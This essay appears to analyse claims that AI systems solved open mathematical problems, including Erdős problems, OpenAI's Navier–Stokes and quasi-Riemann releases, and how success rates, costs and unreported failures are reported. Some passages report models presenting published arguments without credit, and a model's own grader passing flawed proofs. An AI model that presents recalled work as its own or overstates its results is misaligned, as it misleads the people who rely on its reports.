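On a benchmark with a fixed budget, the main obstacle may be background results that Mathlib lacks, as in the unit distance proof, rather than the new argument. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the rest builds the tools for it. If cost were proportional to length, an argument that cost $20 to write in Lean would cost about $303 with its background, just over the $300 limit of FrontierMath Erdős. A model that had found the argument would then score zero.

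The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, and many combinatorial problems need far less background. But the example shows that scores could rise as Mathlib grows, even if the models stay the same. To compare models from different years fairly, testers would have to give them the same version of the library.

Missing definitions also limit which fields a formal benchmark can cover. FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Problems about whole numbers and networks usually meet this condition, but much of geometry does not. In theoretical computer science, the obstacle may be the length of formal proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large in that field, which would explain why so few of its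 theorems exist in Lean.

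## When AI is said to have solved an open problem, was it open and is the solution new?

Lean accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is new or was published decades ago, so people have to search the literature to establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff gave the impression that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had actually searched the literature.

Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted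 their mistake.

Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to eleven more.

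The Decoder defended this kind of literature search as useful, especially where the relevant papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms. A paper that settles an Erdős problem may never mention Erdős, so a keyword search can miss it. Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The announcement was still wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved", even though "found solutions" can mean either locating them or working them out.

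### Degrees of novelty

Tao started a public page that tracks what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column. Most of these contributions were literature searches like Sawhney's. In many other cases, a model had combined existing theorems into a new or better solution, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

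Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, use four categories to sort the results of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics system:

- **Literature identification:** the system reports that a published paper already solves the problem.
- **Independent rediscovery:** the system works out a solution, and people later find one in the literature.
- **Partial solution:** the system is the first to settle one part of a problem with several parts.
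- **Autonomous resolution:** the system finds the first correct solution, as far as the researchers can tell.

These categories record who came first, not how much invention a solution needed.

| Result | What mathematicians had already published | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 333 (Aletheia) | A complete solution | Literature identification |
| Problem 1089 (Aletheia) | The answer, in a passing remark from 1981 | Independent rediscovery |
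| Problem 652 (Aletheia) | Theorems that immediately give the answer | Autonomous resolution |
| Problems 401, 728 and 729 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Similar arguments by Carl Pomerance | Autonomous resolution |
| Problem 1051 (Aletheia) | A standard technique and solutions to related problems | Autonomous resolution |

Problem 1051 asks whether certain infinite sums are always irrational, meaning that they never equal a fraction. Aletheia's solution looks at the tail of the sum, which is everything after some chosen term. Students meet the same idea in the proof that *e* = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … is irrational. If *e* were a fraction *p*/*q*, multiplying it by *q*! would give a whole number. Multiplying the terms up to 1/*q*! by *q*! gives whole numbers too, so *q*! times the tail would also have to be whole. But *q*! times the tail is

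1/(*q* + 1) + 1/((*q* + 1)(*q* + 2)) + … < 1/*q*

which is more than 0 and less than 1. Aletheia combined this kind of argument with a known criterion for irrationality. Feng and colleagues could not point to a human argument that had directly inspired the solution, and they tentatively call the problem "slightly non-trivial". Mathematicians working with Aletheia and another Gemini system later generalised the result into a research paper.

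### From 700 problems to five new answers

Aletheia's record on the Erdős problems is unusually informative because Feng and colleagues, on Tao's advice, reported how many proofs remained after each stage of checking. In one week of December 2025, the system attempted all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. A language model built into Aletheia judged its proofs and passed 212, which the researchers then examined.

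| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Passed by Aletheia's own grader | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Of the 212 answers that Aletheia's grader passed, 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws.

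Fifty of the 63 correct answers were worthless because they answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Usually Aletheia had used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because it hadn't been given the conventions of Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can mean an operation over pairs of numbers with a given sum (for 6, pairs such as 2 and 4) or with a given product (for 6, pairs such as 2 and 3). A problem about one operation can become trivial when it is read as being about the other. In the case of Problem 75, Erdős himself had misstated the problem in a paper, and Bloom's site had copied it accurately. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version, which was also nontrivial.

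Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already known. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature and rediscovered the other three. Of the remaining five answers, two were complete solutions and three were partial. Feng and colleagues judge that none of these five would merit a research paper by itself and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

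Five is an upper limit. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as its members and outside experts found earlier work. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians seldom publish a result that turns out to be old. They suspect this happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple. Somebody may well have noticed them years ago and not thought them worth publishing.

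### Rediscovery or recall?

The three rediscovered solutions are difficult to classify because Aletheia may have worked them out itself or may have reproduced them from its training data without a citation. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish these possibilities, though each has limits.

The team searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had taken its solutions directly from published ones. Logs are good evidence of what a system looked up during an attempt, but they can't show what it learned in training, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data as if the argument were new.

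Comparing the new proof with the old one can reveal more, especially if the proofs are long. Suppose recall and rediscovery seem equally likely until you find that both proofs use the same odd construction. If a model that recalls the paper would use it 60% of the time and a model that doesn't would use it 2% of the time, the odds become 30 to 1 in favour of recall. For a two-line counterexample, the figures might be 90% and 50%, and the odds only 1.8 to 1. Aletheia solved problem 397 with a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. This agreement is weak evidence that any of them had seen it before.

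A training cutoff gives firmer evidence when the published solution is recent, because a model without web access can't recall a proof that appeared after its training data ended. But testing whether a model could have rediscovered the 1981 remark about problem 1089 would require training a capable model only on text written before 1981.

The last kind is a dated record of who searched the literature, where, and with what terms. A search can disprove a claim of novelty by finding an earlier solution, but finding none doesn't prove the claim. A search would still have prevented some embarrassment over problem 333, which social media users briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving although Aletheia had already located a published solution. Anyone announcing a new proof can easily use a second model to search for an earlier one.

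### Axiom and the ten results of August 2026

Companies kept announcing results that experts found less original than they sounded. In February 2026, Howlett reported in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that Axiom Math had made headlines by answering several research-level questions. One of the company's recent proofs turned out to come from a literature search that someone had misdescribed. Howlett does not say which proof it was or how the mistake arose, so we can't tell whether the company was careless or its system had presented an old proof as its own.

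At the beginning of August, OpenAI released ten results by an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI wrote in the original announcement, quoted at the time by Willison (2026), that the problems had gone ten years or more with "no progress on the main result". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about two of the most exciting results.

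One of the ten results in the OpenAI paper improves the best upper bound on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the paper presented as its own. Miller called the paper's treatment of earlier work deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct.

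Another result shows that some groups are not sofic. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube, and a group that is not sofic can't be approximated in a certain way by simpler groups. Astra's key step joined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge complained mainly about the publicity. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the new paper, but that the press release left them out to sound impressive.

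OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it would make small updates to the paper. It also removed the sentence about a decade without progress from its announcement. The revised version, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, claims that each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

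The missing credit is easier to establish than the motive. Under the US government's definition, plagiarism is research misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and Scientific American reports no investigation that found this. The model's behavior does not fully excuse the missing credit, because OpenAI says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and those people could have searched for earlier versions of each key step. OpenAI also had reason to expect the problem, because systems in First Proof's second round had used published arguments without citing them.

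The theorems are still new. Nobody had exhibited a non-sofic group before, and the reported complaints are about credit rather than correctness. The August results belong on the part of the scale where a model combines published ideas to prove something new.

### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

The dispute in September was about unpublished ideas. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements to prove. Statements A and B are that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D are that it can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed to act on the fluid.

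Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the decisive approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together blow up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, every term in the sum sin *x* + (sin 2*x*)/2 + (sin 4*x*)/4 + … is a smooth wave, but the total has no finite slope anywhere. By 2023 the pair had produced a blow-up with a rough force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The remaining step was to make the total force smooth.

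Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who would release the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later, took that step for the Euler equations. They worked privately, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had the result on August 15 and a Lean proof a week later. Buckmaster announced the result just before midnight on September 7. About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved statements C and D for the Navier–Stokes equations.

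Buckmaster made several allegations and asked questions without claiming to know the answers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) addresses most of them.

| What Buckmaster alleged or asked | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI started work after information about the pair's progress had reached it. | It started on September 1 after a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen. It realised later that the rumour concerned the pair. |
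| OpenAI's use of an outside force was a warning sign, because hardly anyone else was working that way. | It gave all four official statements to its agents. Neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. |
| Had the model trained on the drafts that the pair put into Codex? | Nobody accessed their data to solve the problem. It was unlikely, but OpenAI could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models. |

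According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster also claims that on a September 6 call, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he might go public, Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Bubeck said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, and he thought an Anthropic employee should not co-author that rewrite.

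Both sides therefore agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Even a rumour without any mathematics is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth the cost of running 10,000 agents. It is much less clear whether OpenAI also benefited from the pair's ideas.

The similarity between the proofs is weak evidence that it did. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. But both groups relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers anyone could read, and OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet. Statements C and D also mention an outside force, so the agents didn't need a leak to consider using one. OpenAI's system had first solved a different Euler problem, without an outside force, using what Bubeck called totally different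 means.

It is still unknown whether OpenAI's model was trained on the pair's drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science could not determine which kind of account Buckmaster had. The dates don't settle the question. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, nearly two weeks after the pair got their result, and it switched its agents to a further-trained version during the effort. Popular AI found no evidence that the drafts were in the training data, and Buckmaster says he does not know whether they were. He has called for an independent investigation.

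Such an investigation could search the training data for passages from the drafts. It could also repeat the experiment with a version of the model that had seen no data from after July. If that version succeeded, it would show that OpenAI's system did not need the pair's final breakthrough, but a failure would prove little because the older version would probably be weaker in general. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that outsiders can't trace the ideas without this kind of access.

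OpenAI conceded that Buckmaster and Alpöge came first on the Euler problem with an outside force. TNW treats OpenAI's offer to recognise their priority as a sign that the allegations had some basis. This inference is weak because both sides say OpenAI made its first offers on September 6, before Buckmaster went public.

OpenAI's account of how much people helped also changed. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. In its published account, OpenAI says staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Even with this much direction, the agents may have supplied all the mathematics.

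Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists had been looking for a blow-up without an outside force, whereas OpenAI's solution used one. On September 17, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never produce a blow-up without such a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled and the main problem still open. Using an outside force limited the result but was not a trick, since the official problem description had allowed it since 2000. The AI-assisted Navier–Stokes result that Tao discussed in November does not use an outside force.

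Mathematicians' organisations and leading mathematicians were divided between admiration and alarm. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medallists signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding. Tao worried that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas if a company could overtake them after hearing only a rumour. That would also make it harder to check whether an AI result is new, because more of the relevant work would be private.

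### Why experts accept the unit distance result

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 caused much less argument. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10-by-10 square grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart, 180 pairs are at that distance. If you shrink the grid so that neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, the number rises to 268. Two points are now one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

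Larger grids offer more such coincidences. With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows roughly like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the exact growth rate remained unknown, so the model refuted the conjecture but did not fully answer Erdős's original question.

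The conjecture was almost certainly open. It was one of the best-known problems in its field, and specialists had worked on it for 80 years, so a forgotten solution was far less likely than for an obscure entry on Bloom's list. OpenAI also showed the proof to mathematicians before announcing it and published their comments with it, whereas in October 2025 outsiders had discovered the mistake after the posts went up. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that nine of the mathematicians, including Bloom, signed a paper verifying the result.

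The mathematicians also identified the argument's use of number theory as new. Litt said the disproof was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come.

Despite this acceptance, one mathematician objects that the AI-written paper fails to cite closely related ideas, in a passage that a reader posted under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Colleagues assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know it, but that assumption makes no sense for a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". The theorem was new by any standard, but it is harder to say how much of the method used to prove it was new.

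Mathematicians soon used the new ideas, and OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the disproof. In one of them, Bloom and three colleagues refuted the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a finite set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums of two members but nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has seven products but ten sums.

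## What do attempts, budgets and unreported failures do to a success rate?

The unit distance result shows that an OpenAI model could solve one famous problem. OpenAI found the solution while evaluating the model, and outsiders can't tell from a single success how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

In a July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, later published as an essay, Tao complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from "controlled scientific conditions". He said that developers leave out their failures, their costs and how much humans helped, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

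An expert who reads the finished proof can often judge its overlap with the literature. Outsiders depend on the developer for the other three. In April, Quanta Magazine had quoted Tao describing AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. They add, as a fifth shortcoming, that nobody runs different models on the same problems, so we can't tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve them.

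Tao also expects commercial pressure to distort the figures. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer can solve more problems by attempting more, and it can raise its success rate by attempting easier ones. It can't do either if someone else chooses the problems.

### How repeated attempts raise a score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail on a problem in one run and solve it in the next. Suppose it solves a problem with probability *p* in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

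1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

A developer could truthfully report that the same model solves 10% of problems with one attempt each or 65% with ten. A mathematician who asks once should expect the 10% rate. The 65% rate is useful only to someone who can pay for ten attempts and recognise the correct one. Lean makes a correct formal proof easy to recognise, but with written proofs somebody may have to read nine wrong arguments to find the right one.

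The formula applies to a single problem. On a set of problems, extra attempts usually help less, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose two models each solve ten out of 100 problems in a single run. The first has a 10% chance on every problem, so after ten runs it will have solved about 65. The second solves the same ten every time, so it will still have solved only ten.

Real models fall somewhere in between. In Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath runs, GPT-5 had solved 29% of the problems after one run and 46% after 32. If it had a 29% chance on every problem in each run, it would have solved practically all of them. Faulty answer keys explain only part of the gap. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in every attempt and two others in one attempt out of three. Its 172 completed attempts at 56 further conjectures all failed. If each of those attempts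 had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%.

Repeated successes can also show whether a model keeps finding the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

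### What a solution costs when failures count

A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution on FrontierMath Erdős costs about $10,000. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so someone who saw only those two costs would underestimate the average cost of a solution by a factor of about 40.

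In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, which it described as "a selection", and gave a cost for the successes but not for the failed attempts. Willison understood the announcement to mean that each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Later that month the blogger Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. If every failure had cost $2,000 too, each solution would have cost $100,000. But Persiflage did not know how close the source was to OpenAI and admitted that the number matched his expectations. A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results. If so, OpenAI solved more than ten problems, and the true rate could be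 well above 2%.

### How much ten problems can show

Chance affects a score even when the organisers report every attempt. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. Imagine that the test problems are a random draw from a large pool, and that the model can solve a share π of the pool. The interval contains every value of π for which the observed score *s* on *n* problems is within 1.96 standard errors:

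|*s* − π| ≤ 1.96 × √(π(1 − π)/*n*)

If a model's true success rate π is 0.6, the standard error over ten problems is √(0.24/10) ≈ 0.155. A score of nine out of ten is 0.3 above π, just within 1.96 standard errors (0.304). A model that can solve only 60% of such problems could therefore plausibly score nine out of ten.

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, October | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
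| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 | 1% to 10% |
| Each of the other four models, FrontierMath Erdős | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5% |

The October round of First Proof is weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Astra, even though both faced the same ten problems. They had the same outcome on six. Of the other four, ProofCouncil alone solved three and Astra alone solved one. If each of these four had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in favor of either system, would occur 10 times in 16.

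Larger sets reduce the role of chance. For 372 successes in 4,000 attempts, the interval is only 8% to 10%. But the calculation assumes the problems were drawn at random, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out bias in how they were chosen.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI's o3 scored differently on FrontierMath depending on how it was run. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% in December 2024 without stating the computing budget. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%.

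Epoch AI offered several possible explanations for the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and its own. OpenAI may have used more computing or a more powerful harness, and the two organisations tested different subsets of the benchmark, with 180 problems for OpenAI's score and 290 for Epoch AI's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four standard errors. The different subsets can't explain all of it either, if the 290 problems included the earlier 180. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solutions, so even if o3 had solved none of the other 110, it would have scored about 16% on all 290, compared with the roughly 10% Epoch AI found. In that case, some of the gap must come from the computing, the harness or changes to the model.

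Counting several attempts as one could produce a gap of this size. By the formula above, a model with a 10% chance on every problem would solve 27% of them at least once in three attempts. There is no evidence that OpenAI counted this way, and judging by GPT-5's record, a real model would probably gain less from two extra runs.

Both scores may be accurate under their own conditions. But a customer who expected the released model to solve a quarter of the problems would have been disappointed, and a competitor's model that scored 15% in Epoch AI's set-up would have looked worse than o3 when it was better.

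### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased internal model, the largest release of AI mathematics so far. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which provides a denominator for a success rate. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%.

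| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |

Either 9% or 6% is a fair summary, as long as the reader knows what it counts. Some of the most important results are partial. TechSpot says that the release contained progress related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems then still open, but it did not solve all three.

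In the most celebrated paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It follows that the number of primes up to *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For *x* = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, while the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10⁸. Nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width before. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis superseded the result six weeks later.

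#### How OpenAI chose the problems

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI does not explain where the 4,000 problems came from. A 9% success rate would be modest if most of them were neglected questions, but astonishing if specialists had tried them for decades. Leech and colleagues call them "major" open problems. They also report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model resolved 18% of those and about 8% of the other 3,500. It would then have done better on the problems that AI systems consider important, which would be evidence against the idea that it solved mostly obscure ones. But OpenAI may not have tried all 500, and an AI ranking is a poor substitute for the judgement of specialists.

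*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes short comments that mathematicians sent to the blog. One of them, Xiaolei Wu, looked first at the list for group theory and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu had expected this about a year later. The success rate on well-known problems may therefore have been far above 9% in some fields and, if so, lower in others.

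The choice of problems may also explain the conflict with the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, since the earlier problems could have been easier for the model. Leech and colleagues take the 45% figure from a post by Elliot Glazer and do not describe the problems or conditions behind it. For example, if 400 of the 4,000 problems resembled the earlier set and the model solved 45% of them, it would have solved 180. It would then need to solve only 192 of the other 3,600, or about 5%, to reach 372.

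More attempts per problem could have a similar effect. A model with a 9% chance on every problem would solve about 43% of them at least once in six attempts. Without knowing the conditions behind the 45%, we can't conclude that the model got worse, or that either number is wrong.

#### Prompts, human help and cost

According to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. This would leave much less room for human guidance than in the Navier–Stokes effort, where staff moved ideas between groups of agents. But a prompt can contain a hint, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, the same ten that come with summaries of the model's reasoning.

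Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing behind an average result, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true figure could be higher, because a failed attempt may run until it hits its limit. The quasi-Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing than average.

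#### Lean proofs and corrections

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results in Lean, or 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three. Buzzard counted 290. About 35% of the papers have a Lean proof of their main result if we exclude the 38 or so whose code does not state the paper's main theorem.

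By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 papers besides the three withdrawn, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some papers depend on others, so one mistake could invalidate several results. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10.

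Even so, errors would have to be very common to change the overall rate much. If 60% of the 372 results have no Lean proof and one in ten of those is wrong, removing the roughly 22 incorrect results would lower the rate from 9.3% to 8.7%. The uncertainty about how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems matters much more.

#### What mathematicians thought

Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians used words like "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the release, nicknamed the "Mathpocalypse", shocked even the most adamant sceptics.

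Some of the praise came from people whose own work the model had used. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks and two papers that use it appeared in solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann result "complete science fiction", and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal.

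Experts who studied that proof for two weeks remained impressed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University calls it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, describes it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would.

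Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, was much more critical. He accused OpenAI of damaging the mathematical community for financial gain, and complained that it had named no authors and bypassed the journals. He also said that it had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed, which he thinks any serious scientific discussion requires. His complaint about the failures goes a little too far, since the figure of 4,000 implies a failure rate of about 91%, but one total can't show which kinds of problems the model failed on. Other mathematicians worried more about their profession than about the evidence. Henry Bradford, for instance, feared that bright young people would lose the incentive to spend years learning the subject.

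OpenAI says it drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. It did not accept all of them. According to TechSpot, the group had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop tools for science. If developers stopped, outsiders would also learn less about what the strongest unreleased models can do.

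### What a report has to state

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a success rate:

1. **The problems.** The report should say who chose them and show that the list was complete before the first attempt. A developer that wants to keep its list secret can publish an encrypted copy in advance, as First Proof did with its solutions.
2. **The attempts.** It should give the number of attempts at each problem and say whether one success among them was enough.
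3. **The budget.** This means the limits on money, time and computing, the harness and tools, and the total cost with failures included.
4. **The human input.** The report should include the prompts and any hints, and say whether people decided which attempts to continue. In First Proof's first round, nobody verified this.
5. **The failures.** A list of the unsolved problems is much more useful than their number, because experts can then judge how hard they were.

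Tao quotes a similar request from the Leiden Declaration that papers include a section disclosing the tools and computational resources behind them. The declaration is a set of recommendations that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026. This disclosure covers the results in a paper, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the attempts that never led to a paper. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao urged mathematicians in his lecture to set the rules themselves rather than leave them to outsiders.

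Even one sentence disclosing which problems were attempted can let readers calculate a success rate. OpenAI said that its September effort covered all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open at the time, and its agents solved one, Navier–Stokes. The success rate on those six was therefore one in six, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 56%. But OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes during the effort, so the problems did not receive equal budgets. The agents might have made more progress on the other five if they had stayed on them.
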